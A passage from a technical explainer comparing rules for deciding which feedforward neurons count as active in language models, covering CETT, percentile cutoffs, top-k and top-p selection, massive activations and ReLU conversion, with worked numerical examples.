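CETT = ‖sum of the inactive neurons' outputs‖ / ‖sum of all neurons' outputs‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A CETT of 0.2 means the missing part is one fifth as long as the layer's full output.

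On token A, a cutoff of 0.5 on the absolute product makes neurons 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 inactive. The write vectors are at right angles, so the combined length of these outputs follows from Pythagoras' theorem:

√(0.07² + 0.05² + 0.12² + 0.07² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.17

The layer's full output has length 3.46, which gives a CETT of 0.05. The same calculation works for any firing rule, including those that don't use the output norm.

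| Rule applied to token A | Active neurons | Sparsity | CETT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value above 0 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 50% | 0.24 |
| Absolute gate value above 0.5 | 1, 2, 3 | 62.5% | 0.24 |
| Absolute product above 0.5 | 1, 2, 5 | 62.5% | 0.05 |
| Absolute product above 1 | 1, 2 | 75% | 0.24 |

At 62.5% sparsity, a cutoff on the gate value causes almost five times the error of a cutoff on the product. The gate-sign rule removes four neurons at a CETT of 0.24, while the product rule can remove six with the same error. Nearly all of the difference comes from neuron 5.

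### Searching for the largest acceptable cutoff

CETT doesn't determine a cutoff by itself, since a higher cutoff usually gives both more sparsity and more error. Zhang and colleagues set a limit on the error and look for the highest cutoff that stays within it:

1. Run the model on sample text and record the neurons' output norms.
2. Take about 1,000 quantiles of these norms as candidate cutoffs. Each quantile is the value below which a certain share of the norms fall.
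3. Choose an upper bound for CETT.
4. Test the middle candidate. If its CETT is within the bound, continue with the higher candidates, and otherwise with the lower ones.
5. Repeat with the middle of the remaining range, and keep the highest cutoff that met the bound.

This is a binary search, which halves the candidates at each step, so about ten tests are enough for 1,000 candidates. Suppose the candidates for token A are 0.06, 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2, and the bound is 0.2. The search first tests 0.5 and gets a CETT of 0.05, which is within the bound. It then tests 1 and gets 0.24, which is too high, so it returns 0.5. With a bound of 0.3, it would accept 1, and neuron 5 would become inactive.

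With the search, researchers choose an acceptable error instead of an arbitrary cutoff, and error is easier to compare between models. Zhang and colleagues recommend a bound of 0.2. They trained four models of 1.3 billion parameters, each with a different activation function (SwiGLU, ReLU, ReGLU or squared ReLU), and tested them at different levels of sparsity. Accuracy was fairly stable in all four until CETT reached about 0.2, and fell faster beyond it. This shared turning point supports using one bound for all four functions. But the models were small and had the same training data and nearly the same architecture, so the result doesn't establish that 0.2 is right for other models.

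The method became known for its result on LLaMA-2 7B, a SwiGLU model from 2023. Zhang and colleagues collected output norms on about 131,000 tokens from Wikipedia and two other large text collections. Removing the roughly 70% of neurons with the smallest outputs gave an average CETT of 0.2. The model's average score on six benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense and school mathematics, fell by about 1%. At 95% sparsity, the score fell by more than 5%. The relation between CETT and sparsity was similar in the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions.

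At the time, most work on sparse activation relied on the exact zeros that ReLU produces. The LLaMA-2 result showed that a SwiGLU model could also work without most of its neurons on a typical token. The figure is less useful for current models, and results on newer Llama models conflict.

### Setting cutoffs by percentile

Another approach is to choose the sparsity in advance and measure the resulting loss of accuracy. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024) do this with gate values in *CATS*. For a target of 70% sparsity, they run the model on 500 samples of web text and set each layer's cutoff at the 70th percentile of its absolute gate values. When the model is in use, the program computes every gate value, sets those with absolute values below the cutoff to zero, and leaves the rest unchanged. It can then skip the up weights and write vectors of the inactive neurons.

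The table gives average accuracy on eight tasks, mostly common sense, science and reading comprehension, without retraining. The last column shows the results when Lee and colleagues replaced SiLU with ReLU.

| Model | Unchanged | 50% sparsity | 70% sparsity | 90% sparsity | ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 69.9% | 68.9% | 67.1% | 43.7% | 32.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 65.9% | 64.3% | 61.4% | 47.6% | 35.3% |
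| Llama 2 13B | 68.7% | 68.1% | 66.2% | 48.1% | 33.5% |

Lee and colleagues say the models keep about 99% of their original performance at 50% sparsity. The 13-billion-parameter Llama does keep about 99%, but Mistral keeps 98.5% and the smaller Llama 97.6%. Accuracy collapses in all three models between 70% and 90% sparsity.

Replacing SiLU with ReLU did even more damage. ReLU sets to zero exactly the neurons that the gate-sign rule labels inactive, but it also changes positive gate values, for example by raising 0.73 to 1. Some of the damage may come from the second change, so the comparison doesn't measure how much harm comes from using the rule to skip neurons.

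Lee and colleagues found that a target of 70% corresponded to a cutoff of about 0.15. SiLU's negative outputs can exceed this in magnitude, so their rule still counts some neurons with negative gates as active. Whether neuron 5 is active would depend on the target, since a stricter one could raise the cutoff above 0.28.

TEAL, a method from Liu and colleagues, applies percentile cutoffs to the inputs of all seven weight matrices in a transformer block, four in attention and three in the feedforward layer. The cutoff is a firing rule only at the last feedforward matrix, which contains the write vectors and takes the products as input. At the gate and up matrices, TEAL sets small entries of the token's vector to zero, which slightly changes every neuron's readings but doesn't turn any neuron off. The share of inactive neurons can therefore differ from the model-wide sparsity. At 50% model-wide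 sparsity, about 60% of the products in a middle layer of Llama 2 7B were set to zero.

Liu and colleagues divide the sparsity among the seven matrices by starting with none and trying a slight increase at each matrix in turn. They keep the increase that causes the smallest error in the block's output, and repeat until the block reaches its target, which is the same for every block. In every block of Llama 3 70B, this procedure gave more sparsity to the products than to the inputs of the gate and up matrices.

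A likely reason is the shape of the distributions. The entries of the token's vector are roughly normally distributed, while the products follow something closer to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak at zero and longer tails. Liu and colleagues derive the error from removing the smallest values when the values and weights are independent and normally distributed:

relative error = √(p − 2tφ(t))

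Here p is the sparsity, t is the cutoff divided by the standard deviation of the values, and φ is the normal density. Removing the half of the values that are smallest in magnitude gives an error of 0.27, compared with 0.71 for removing a random half. With a Laplace distribution, the 0.27 would fall to 0.18.

Even a Laplace distribution would give an error of 0.35 at 70% sparsity, above the 0.2 that Zhang and colleagues measured in LLaMA-2 7B. Either a few neurons account for more of the layer's output than this distribution implies, or the small outputs partly cancel one another.

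At 40% model-wide sparsity, TEAL lowered Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on six tasks from 68.1% to 66.2%. At 50%, accuracy fell to 63.4%. Llama 3 70B fell from 80.4% to 79.3% at 40% sparsity and to 78.3% at 50%. When Liu and colleagues compared TEAL with CATS on Llama 2 7B at 40% sparsity, perplexity rose from 5.07 to 5.22 with TEAL and to 43.8 with CATS. This is a poor test of whether the gate is a good place to apply a threshold. CATS does not sparsify attention or the gate matrix, so it had to set about 90% of the gate values to zero to reach 40% over the whole model.

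Their comparison within a single layer is more informative. In a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, they computed all the gate values and then reduced the work at the up matrix in two ways, either removing small entries from its input, as TEAL does, or skipping neurons with small gate values, as CATS does. TEAL's approach caused less error in the products at every level of sparsity. Liu and colleagues explain that the gate value doesn't indicate how large the up value is, so CATS can drop neurons with a large up value. Neuron 5 is an example with a cutoff of 0.5.

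Szatkowski and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion on newer models, using cutoffs relative to each token's own values. The gate values tolerated less sparsity than the layer's input in ten of the thirteen pretrained models they tested. They therefore consider it wasteful to compute the gate values only to decide what to skip. The products tolerated more sparsity than the gate values in all thirteen models. The evidence favors the product or the output norm over the gate value for an analyst who wants to know which neurons contribute to the output and doesn't need to save computation.

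### Differences between layers

A single cutoff for a whole model would count more neurons as active in layers with larger outputs, even if the neurons' relative contributions were the same. Zhang and colleagues found that the average output norm in LLaMA-2 7B grows with depth, although the distributions look much the same across layers once each is scaled by its layer's largest value. Suppose a deeper layer had the same readings as the eight-neuron example on token A, but its write vectors were ten times as long. All eight output norms would exceed the 0.5 cutoff, so sparsity would fall from 62.5% to zero. Yet the neurons would contribute in the same proportions, and removing the same five would still give a CETT of 0.05.

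Setting a separate cutoff for each layer, using either a percentile or a bound on CETT, solves this problem. A percentile gives every layer the same sparsity on the sample text, so it can't be used to compare sparsity between layers. For the same reason, a percentile of each neuron's own activations can't be used to compare models. A bound on CETT gives every layer about the same relative error and lets sparsity differ between layers.

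### Differences between texts

A cutoff that gives the intended sparsity on one text may not give it on another. For example, a cutoff of 0.1 on the absolute product gives 50% sparsity on token A but only 25% on token B, where neurons 1 to 6 are all active. Averaging over many tokens reduces such differences, but only if the sample resembles the text the model will run on.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence that average sparsity is fairly stable. They set cutoffs for Mistral 7B on web text, then trained the model further on three separate tasks with the cutoffs unchanged. For targets of 50%, 70% and 90%, the average sparsity was 49.2%, 68.7% and 87.7%. At the 90% target, this means 12.3% of neurons were active instead of 10%, almost a quarter more. The extra training also changed the model's weights, so the shift isn't due to the text alone.

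Even when sparsity is stable, accuracy can fall much more on some tasks than on others. In Llama 3 8B at 50% sparsity, TEAL lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 78.9% on a test of physical common sense and from 49.8% to 38.1% on school mathematics problems. The mathematics test requires the model to write out a solution, so errors can build up from one token to the next.

Szatkowski and colleagues found similar variation when they measured the highest sparsity at which Gemma 3 models kept 99% of their accuracy on each of several tasks. Easier tasks usually tolerated more sparsity, with many exceptions. The researchers argue that rules calibrated on separate text may not carry over to new tasks, and they recommend methods that need no calibration data. Their results cast doubt on using one calibrated cutoff for every task, but don't show that removing calibration would solve the problem, since any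 rule with a single setting for all tasks would remove too much for some and too little for others.

The effect of a threshold also depends on a token's position. Liu and colleagues found that zeroing small values did much more damage on the first few tokens of a text than on later ones. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of attention layers to give the first tokens an unusually large weight. In tests where the model scores a given text, they therefore zeroed values only in the second half of the text, so their accuracy figures on those tests don't include the effect of zeroing values on the most sensitive tokens.

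A cutoff can remove fewer neurons for the same error when a program processes several texts at once and must use one active set for all of them, because a neuron that matters little for one text often matters for another. Liu and colleagues average each neuron's magnitude over the texts and apply the cutoff to the average. In a middle layer of Llama 2 7B, 60% sparsity with one text gave about the same error as 38% sparsity with four.

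Szatkowski and colleagues also warn that *massive activations*, a few values far larger than the rest, could make thresholds unreliable on unfamiliar text, though they did not test this. CETT seems more vulnerable to these values than a percentile. If neuron 1's product on token A were 100 instead of 2.86, removing all the other neurons would give a CETT of only 0.02. If the sample text had many such tokens, the search could produce a cutoff that removes important neurons on ordinary tokens. An extreme value barely changes a percentile, because it counts as only one value above the cutoff.

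### Small outputs that add up or cancel

A cutoff on individual neurons doesn't limit the combined effect of the neurons it marks inactive. If 10,000 inactive neurons each have an output norm of 0.01, the sum of their outputs has a norm of about 1 when the outputs point in unrelated directions, 100 when they all point the same way, and zero when they form opposing pairs.

CETT distinguishes these cases because it measures the norm of the summed outputs. But its binary search is reliable only if raising the cutoff never reduces the error, and cancellation can violate this condition. Suppose two neurons have outputs that point in opposite directions, with norms of 0.3 and 0.4. A cutoff of 0.35 removes only the smaller output and causes an error with norm 0.3. Raising the cutoff to 0.45 removes both, and the error falls to 0.1. The search could therefore reject a cutoff and never test a higher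 one that meets the bound. Such reversals are probably rare with thousands of neurons and an average over many tokens.

CETT also measures the length of the missing output but not its direction, and later layers may depend on some directions much more than others. That might be why, in Kong and colleagues' experiment, removing negative gate values affected grammar much more in a selected 1% of neurons than in a random 1%. They didn't measure CETT, so the selected neurons may instead have had larger outputs. If the missing outputs were equally long in both cases, a bound on CETT would accept both changes or reject both.

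## Selecting the largest activations on each token

Some rules compare each neuron with the others in the same layer on the same token, so researchers don't have to calibrate a fixed cutoff for each layer on sample text. *Top-k* keeps the k neurons with the largest activation magnitudes. *Top-p* keeps the fewest neurons that together account for a fraction p of the layer's summed magnitude. *Max-p* keeps every neuron whose magnitude is at least a fraction p of the largest one.

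If a₁ ≥ a₂ ≥ … ≥ aₙ are the absolute values at the site, sorted from largest to smallest, the active neurons are:

Top-k: the neurons with values a₁ to aₖ

Top-p: the neurons with values a₁ to aₘ, where m is the smallest number for which a₁ + … + aₘ ≥ p × (a₁ + … + aₙ)

Max-p: the neurons for which aᵢ ≥ p × a₁

The table applies the rules to the absolute products in the eight-neuron example.

| Rule | What it fixes | Active on A | Share of magnitude on A | Active on B | Share of magnitude on B |
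|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 2 | Number of neurons | 1, 2 | 80% | 2, 5 | 79% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | Minimum share of magnitude | 1, 2, 5 | 94% | 2, 3, 5 | 91% |
| Max-p, p = 0.2 | Minimum size relative to the largest | 1, 2, 5 | 94% | 2, 5 | 79% |

On token A, neuron 1 accounts for 49% of the summed magnitude. Adding neuron 2 brings the share to 80%, and adding neuron 5 brings it to 94%, so top-p stops there. The number of neurons top-p selects can vary between tokens. With p at 0.6, it would select neurons 1 and 2 on token A but only neuron 2 on token B.

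Each rule in effect applies a cutoff that varies from token to token. Neuron 5's product is larger in magnitude on token A (−0.81) than on token B (−0.76), but top-2 counts the neuron as active only on token B, because fewer neurons have larger products there.

Top-2 makes six of the eight neurons inactive on every token. The researcher chose this 75% sparsity by choosing the rule, so they can't report it as a finding about the model. They could report how accurate the model remains at that sparsity, or how many different neurons the rule selects over a whole text. With top-p, the number of active neurons is a measurement, but of how unevenly the magnitude is distributed. If all eight products were equal, top-p at 0.9 would count all eight neurons as active, however small the products were.

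None of the three rules depends on the overall scale of the values, so the larger outputs of deeper layers don't affect which neurons count as active. But this also hides real differences in how much a layer adds to a token's vector. If every product on token A shrank to a thousandth of its size, the active sets would stay the same, even though the layer would add almost nothing.

### How the rules compare in real models

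Szatkowski and colleagues compared the three rules on the smallest model in each family they studied: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2.5 0.5B. They varied k and p and plotted average accuracy on nine tasks against the resulting sparsity. Top-k and top-p gave nearly the same curves, while max-p did worse in some settings.

The three rules give similar results because they all rank neurons by magnitude and differ only in where they stop. On any token, the smaller of any two active sets therefore lies within the larger. Max-p may do worse because its cutoff depends only on the largest activation. One unusually large activation raises the cutoff for every other neuron, even if those neurons together hold much of the total magnitude.

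The curves are averages over many tokens, so they don't show that top-k and top-p select the same neurons on a particular token. The two rules are nearly interchangeable for choosing a sparsity level, but they will give different results in comparisons of individual tokens, because only top-p lets the number of selected neurons vary from token to token.

Szatkowski and colleagues also tested a more general version of top-p, which raises each magnitude to a power L before adding:

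a₁ᴸ + … + aₘᴸ ≥ p × (a₁ᴸ + … + aₙᴸ)

When the exponent L is 1, this is ordinary top-p. Setting L = 2 squares the magnitudes, which gives large values more weight. On Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the relation between sparsity and accuracy was about the same for L = 0.5, 1 and 2.

This result holds only if researchers adjust p when they change the exponent. With p fixed at 0.9, token A has six active neurons for L = 0.5, three for L = 1 and two for L = 2. Two papers that both use "top-p at 0.9" could therefore report very different neuron counts if only one used squared magnitudes.

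Szatkowski and colleagues prefer top-p to top-k because the same values of p work across models of different sizes. The same k does not work well across models, even within a family. Gemma 3 1B has 6,912 neurons in each feedforward layer and Gemma 3 27B has 21,504, so k = 1,000 would keep 14% of each layer's neurons in the smaller model and 5% in the larger. Expressing k as a percentage removes that difference, but larger models usually tolerate more sparsity, so most values of k have no visible effect on their accuracy. A researcher then has to search for the range where accuracy begins to fall. With top-p, accuracy falls more smoothly.

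In Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5, a given p also produced similar sparsity between the two families and across most layers, except for some early ones. Similarly shaped distributions of values would explain this, since the sparsity from top-p depends on a distribution's shape and not its width. At p = 0.9, sparsity is about 35% for normally distributed values and about 41% for a Laplace distribution, which is closer to what Liu and colleagues found for the products.

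A value of p that gives similar sparsity in two models may reduce accuracy more in one than in the other. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models keep their accuracy at lower values of p. They can try the same list of values on every model, but still have to test which ones preserve a particular model's accuracy.

### Massive activations

Massive activations can distort top-p and max-p as well as CETT. If neuron 1's product on token A were again 100, it would account for 97% of the summed magnitude, and neuron 1 would be the only active neuron under both top-p at 0.9 and max-p at 0.2. Neurons 2 and 5 would become inactive although their outputs had not changed, and sparsity under top-p would rise from 62.5% to 87.5%. Top-2 would still select neurons 1 and 2.

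Szatkowski and colleagues found that, for a given p, a few layers had unusually high sparsity, particularly in the gate values of Gemma 3 27B. They suspect that massive activations caused this but didn't investigate further. They add that rounding may make some values count as inactive even at p = 1, which should keep every value. In the 16-bit number format bfloat16, for example, representable numbers near 400 are 2 apart, so adding 0.5 to 400 gives 400. A running total can therefore reach the full sum before the program has added the smallest values.

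*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) helps to predict where this distortion will occur. It traces "massive activations", a term that usually refers to huge entries in a token's vector, through Llama and Qwen models. These entries appear on only a few tokens and in a few positions of the vector. Feedforward neurons in one or two early layers add them, and they persist because each later layer only adds its own output to the vector. Near the end of the model, one or more layers cancel them by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the second feedforward layer creates the massive activations and the second to last removes them. The layers in between typically add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller at the same positions.

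The neurons responsible have gate and up weights that point in nearly the same direction. When a token's vector aligns with that direction, the gate and up values are both large, and their product grows roughly with the square of the vector's length. The neurons' write vectors also have unusually large entries, which further increase the output.

*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same kind of sudden jump in Qwen3-4B, at layer 7 on the first token of the text. Before each feedforward layer, the model normalizes each token's vector and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. At layer 7, this step already makes the first token's vector longer than the other tokens' vectors, and the feedforward layer then amplifies it much more. In the model families the paper examines, the affected values grow several hundredfold within a single layer.

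*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traced massive activations to a single entry of the feedforward layer's input. In Llama 3.2 1B, this is entry 894 in the second layer. In one example, its value was 8.8 on the first token, while every other entry was below 2 in absolute value. To test whether this entry was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed the layer random inputs in which they had moved the largest value to entry 894. The output then had massive activations, but it did not when they moved the largest value to either of two other entries.

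They also calculated how much each of the layer's 8,192 neurons would contribute if entry 894 became very large. Neuron 1417 accounted for 99.98% of the sum of squared output norms. In the five other models they studied, two or three neurons usually shared this role.

The exponent L in top-p could matter a great deal here. With L = 2, top-p at 0.9 applied to these output norms would count neuron 1417 as the only active neuron in the layer. With L = 1, the result is less certain. If the remaining 0.02% were spread evenly over the other 8,191 neurons, their output norms would add up to about 1.3 times that of neuron 1417, leaving it with only 44% of the summed magnitude. Top-p at 0.9 would then count thousands of other neurons as active. The average curves that Szatkowski and colleagues compared would hardly show this difference, since it affects one layer on very few tokens.

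Normalization also limits how far the distortion spreads. Outputs in Llama 3.2 1B reach about 400, but each later layer rescales the token's vector before using it, so its neurons don't receive values that large. Counts based on neurons should therefore be most distorted in the early layers that create massive activations and the late layers that cancel them. This is consistent with Gemma 3 27B having few unusual layers, though none of the six models Mao and colleagues studied is a Gemma model.

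It is debatable whether the resulting counts are wrong. When one neuron produces almost all of a layer's output on a token, the others contribute little to that output. But their contributions remain in the token's vector and may matter again once a late layer has cancelled the huge values. Labeling these neurons inactive therefore reflects their small share of the layer's output and doesn't show that they are unimportant to the model.

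The first token's effect on average sparsity depends on the length of the text. Suppose top-p gives almost 100% sparsity on the first token and 60% on every other token. The average is about 60.04% over 1,000 tokens but 68% over five. Researchers using short prompts could avoid this by leaving out the first token or reporting it separately.

Mao and colleagues disagree with Sun and colleagues about part of the mechanism, which affects the choice of where to apply top-k. Sun and colleagues assume that SiLU leaves the gate pre-activations of the affected tokens nearly unchanged, as they observed in Llama 2 7B. Mao and colleagues confirmed that this is approximately true in that model, where the vector of gate values was about 81% as long as the vector of pre-activations. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, however, it was only 16% as long. SiLU keeps at least half of any positive input, so most of the magnitude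 of those pre-activations must have come from negative values. Applying top-k to the absolute gate pre-activations of these tokens would therefore mainly select neurons whose values SiLU shrinks to almost nothing.

### Estimating the cutoff from a normal distribution

Exact top-k finds the k largest values by sorting thousands of numbers for each token, which is slow on the chips that run language models. *Statistical top-k* estimates the cutoff instead. *Spark Transformer* (You, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduced it for a modified version of Google's Gemma 2 2B, trained from scratch. Szatkowski and colleagues cite this work in connection with the layers designed for sparse activation in Gemma 3n, a later Google model.

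The method treats the values in a layer as a sample from a normal distribution. If x is the list of n values, the cutoff is

θ = mean(x) + std(x) × Q(1 − k/n)

where std(x) is the standard deviation and Q gives the point on a standard normal distribution below which a given share of values fall. To keep 8% of the neurons, for example, Q(0.92) is about 1.41, so the cutoff is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean. The program needs only the mean and standard deviation, which it can compute without sorting.

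Unlike the rules above, Spark Transformer's version uses signed values and applies the cutoff before GELU, so a neuron with a strongly negative pre-activation is inactive. On token A of the eight-neuron example, the gate pre-activations have a mean of −0.225 and a standard deviation of 2.26. With k = 2, Q(0.75) is 0.67, which gives a cutoff of about 1.30 and selects neurons 1 and 2. On token B, the cutoff is 0.97 and the rule selects the same two neurons. Ordinary top-2 on the products selected neurons 2 and 5 on token B, because neuron 1's up value is close to zero and neuron 5's is large.

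The program then subtracts the cutoff from every value and replaces negative results with zero. On token A, neuron 1 passes 3 − 1.30 = 1.70 to the activation function, neuron 2 passes 0.70, and the rest pass zero. GELU of zero is zero, so the inactive neurons are exactly off, as they would be with ReLU. You and colleagues subtract the cutoff, rather than only zeroing the values below it, to avoid a sudden jump at the cutoff that could interfere with training.

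Spark Transformer has 13,824 neurons in each feedforward layer, and You and colleagues set k to 1,106, or 8%. The measured share of active neurons stayed close to 8% in all 26 layers from the start of training to the end at 480,000 steps. This wasn't guaranteed, because random initial weights give normally distributed values but training can change the distribution. You and colleagues also prove a bound on the error for values that are independent and normally distributed. With 95% confidence, it only guarantees that the active share is within about 24 percentage points of the 8% target, so the measurements are much better evidence that the method works.

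The approximation could be less accurate elsewhere, especially with a small k. If the products followed a Laplace distribution and the formula were applied to their magnitudes, a target of 8% would make about 9% of neurons active, but a target of 1% would make 3.6% active. A single huge value would also raise the cutoff by raising the mean and the standard deviation. If neuron 1's gate pre-activation on token A were 100, the cutoff for k = 2 would rise to about 36 and only neuron 1 would be active, whereas exact top-2 would still select two neurons.

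You et al. report that Spark Transformer performs about as well as Gemma 2 on standard benchmarks. They chose the 8% limit, so the result shows that a model can learn to work well under it. It doesn't show that the original Gemma 2 needs only 8% of its neurons.

Models trained with the same limit on active neurons can still differ in quality. Spark Transformer (You et al.) also reports a version with top-k before GELU in an otherwise standard layer, trained for one sixth of the usual time. It too had 8% active neurons, but it lost more quality than the Spark version of the layer. The only difference was that each Spark neuron computes its gate reading from the first 1,024 of the 2,304 entries in the token's vector and its up reading from the rest. This split saves computation because the program can choose the active neurons from the gate readings and skip the up readings for the others.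 You et al. did not expect it to improve quality as well.

Statistical top-k added little to training time, whereas a standard approximate top-k operation made training more than ten times slower. Optimizations for sparsity made the trained model generate text up to 1.79 times as fast on a CPU and up to 1.40 times as fast on a GPU. These speedups also reflect a similar limit on attention, which allows each token to attend to at most 256 others.

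### Selecting within each layer or across the whole model

Selecting the top k neurons within each layer, like using a percentile cutoff, can't show that some layers are more active than others. A global rule ranks neurons from all layers together, so it can select more neurons from some layers than from others. Suppose the eight-neuron layer is followed by a deeper one with the same readings but write vectors ten times as long. On token A, selecting the two neurons with the largest output norms in each layer would give neurons 1 and 2 in both. Selecting the four largest across both layers would give neurons 1, 2 and 5 in the deeper layer and only neuron 1 in the earlier one.

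A global ranking is informative only if the values are comparable across layers. Output norms in LLaMA-2 7B grow with depth, for example, so a global ranking by output norm would favor late layers.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, use a score intended to be comparable across layers. It estimates how much a neuron directly raises the model's score for the token it writes next:

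score = SiLU(g·x) × (w·t)

Here w is the neuron's write vector and t is the direction in the token's vector that raises the score of the next token. On each token, Chen and colleagues take the 64 highest-scoring neurons from each layer, then keep the 500 highest-scoring of these.

The formula as printed leaves out the up value, which can give a score the wrong sign. On token A, neuron 2 has a gate value of 1.76 and an up value of −1. If its write vector pointed towards the next token, the formula would give it a high positive score, even though the neuron subtracts that vector and makes the token less likely. The score also measures only a neuron's direct effect on the output. Neurons in early layers may work mainly by changing what later layers compute, so the rule probably undercounts them.

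The limit of 64 neurons per layer makes selection faster, and Chen and colleagues note that raising it to the full width of the layer would give an ordinary global top-500. The two rules differ whenever one layer contains more than 64 of the 500 highest scores, because the limit replaces that layer's excess neurons with lower-scoring ones from other layers. The limit also means that every active set includes neurons from at least eight layers.

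The rule selects 500 neurons on every token, so it can't show that one token activates more neurons than another. Chen and colleagues instead count a neuron as active in an answer if the rule selects it on at least one token, and they report that correct answers to competition mathematics problems activate far fewer neurons than incorrect ones. By this count, a passage of 32 tokens can have anywhere from 500 active neurons, if the rule selects the same ones each time, to 16,000, if it never selects a neuron twice. The count therefore reflects how much the selected set changes from token to token, not how many neurons are active at once. Longer answers can also accumulate more neurons, but Chen and colleagues found the same difference when they compared answers after the same number of tokens.

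They also tried limiting the active set for a whole answer to its highest-scoring neurons, with limits from 2,000 to 200,000. Correct and incorrect answers became easier to tell apart as the limit rose, and were easiest to tell apart with no limit. Chen and colleagues suggest that a low limit discards useful detail. It may also restrict how much the number of active neurons can vary, and that number is what they were trying to compare.

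## Models converted to ReLU

Researchers can avoid choosing a firing rule by replacing SiLU or GELU with ReLU in a trained model, so that inactive neurons output exactly zero. They then train the model further to recover lost performance before counting the zeros. Many papers call the result a *ReLU-fied* model. Converting a model takes much less compute than training a new one from scratch, but the zeros describe the original model only to the extent that its neurons kept their roles during the conversion.

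### Swapping the function and retraining

On token A of the eight-neuron example, replacing SiLU with ReLU zeroes the neurons that are inactive under the gate-sign rule, including neuron 5, whose product was −0.81. It also increases the positive gate values, which changes neuron 1's product from 2.86 to 3 and neuron 2's from −1.76 to −2. Together, these changes shift the layer's output by about 25% of its original length, mostly because of neuron 5.

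Real models do badly when ReLU is swapped in without further training, as Lee and colleagues found with Llama 2 and Mistral. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues showed in *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023) that further training recovers most of the loss. They substituted ReLU for GELU in Falcon 7B, which has plain layers, and for SiLU in the first Llama 7B, which has gated layers, then trained both on 30 billion tokens of web text. The share of activations that were zero rose from 1% to 94% in Falcon and from 0% to 62% in Llama. Average accuracy on nine tasks fell from 66.8% to 65.2% in Falcon and from 68.4% to 67.1% in Llama.

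Some of this small loss may come from the new training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues also fine-tuned versions of Llama with SiLU and GELU. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the SiLU version scored 35.1%, the GELU version 35.9% and the ReLU version about 35%.

The large gap between Falcon and Llama comes from the pre-activations each model had before conversion. The extra training hardly changed the distribution of pre-activations in either model's layers. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that one can therefore predict a model's sparsity before converting it, by measuring how many of its pre-activations are negative. In a gated model, this is the same as applying the gate-sign rule. Llama-3.1-8B's gates are positive about 25% of the time, so simply replacing its activation function with ReLU should produce roughly 75% zeros.

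To get more zeros, they tried a *shifted ReLU*, which subtracts a constant from the pre-activation first:

shifted ReLU(z) = max(0, z − b)

With b = 1, only neurons 1 and 2 would be active on token A, with gate values of 2 and 1. Mirzadeh and colleagues calculated that this shift would remove about 95% of the pre-activations in Llama, and they report accuracy on par with ordinary ReLU after retraining.

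Later work casts doubt on the 95% figure. In *ProSparse*, Song, Han and colleagues (2024) could not reproduce sparsity that high with shifted ReLU or with extra ReLUs inserted elsewhere in the model. *Turbo Sparse* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2024) reports only 71% sparsity for a Llama model with shifted ReLU, compared with 67% for a plain swap to ReLU. One possible explanation is that pre-activations drifted back up during training in these later attempts, which a fixed shift does not prevent.

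*Turbo Sparse* also lists the original Llama 2 7B at 40% sparsity. That can't be a count of exact zeros, because SiLU produces almost none. The increase from 40% to 67% therefore reflects changes in both the model and the firing rule, and doesn't measure how much sparsity the conversion added.

### Why so many pre-activations are negative

About half of a model's pre-activations are negative before training, and usually more are afterwards. *Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues, 2026) attributes the increase to the weights drifting downward early in training.

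Their argument is easiest to follow for a ReLU network trained to minimize squared error. Let aᵢ be the activation of neuron i in some layer, and let vᵢ be the effect that one unit of this activation has on the network's final output, through all the later layers. If y is the target, the loss is

½ ‖a₁v₁ + … + aₙvₙ − y‖²

and its slope with respect to aᵢ is

aᵢ‖vᵢ‖² + (sum over the other neurons j of aⱼ vᵢ·vⱼ) − vᵢ·y

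At the start of training the weights are random and unrelated to the target, so the last term averages zero. Shvetsov and colleagues prove that vᵢ·vⱼ is zero or positive on average. The first term is positive whenever the neuron is active. Lowering an active neuron's activation therefore reduces the loss on average. The network's first outputs are noise, so making them smaller usually improves them.

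The loss gradient for a weight is the gradient for the pre-activation times the weight's input. If that input comes from an earlier ReLU, it is never negative, so gradient descent lowers the weight on average. Lower weights give lower pre-activations, so more of them fall below zero. The pre-activations fall fastest in the first steps, when the loss is largest, and stay shifted downward afterwards.

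Shvetsov and colleagues prove this only for ReLU, and only near the start of training. Their experiments suggest it also happens with GELU and SiLU, though more weakly, since the outputs of these functions are mostly but not always positive. Weights drifted downwards even in a small network trained on random inputs and random targets, so the data isn't the cause. The first layer, whose inputs had not yet passed through an activation function, did not drift. Across several architectures and six activation functions, typically 60% to 80% of pre-activations were negative. The exception was an image model with batch normalization, which interrupts the drift by recentering the values.

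The account would explain why a model trained with SiLU is already well suited to ReLU, since most of its gates are negative before conversion. It's less clear how well the proof applies to large language models, because a transformer's feedforward layer takes as input a normalized vector whose entries can have either sign, so a positive slope at the pre-activation doesn't necessarily lower every weight. The drift alone also can't explain why Falcon had so many more negative pre-activations than Llama.

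Shvetsov and colleagues found nearly 90% zeros in GPT-nano, a very small language model with ReLU, and asked whether so much sparsity does harm. They imposed different levels of sparsity on four small image and language models, scaled each result by the best score for its setting, and fitted a curve to 79 measurements:

relative performance = 0.978 − 0.635 × s^16.72

Here s is the sparsity. They say that performance degrades sharply above about 70%, but their curve steepens at a somewhat higher sparsity. It implies a loss of 0.2 percentage points at 70% sparsity, 1.5 at 80% and 11 at 90%. The curve averages over very different models, so it isn't a limit for every language model, and some converted models do well at about 90%.

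### Training for more zeros

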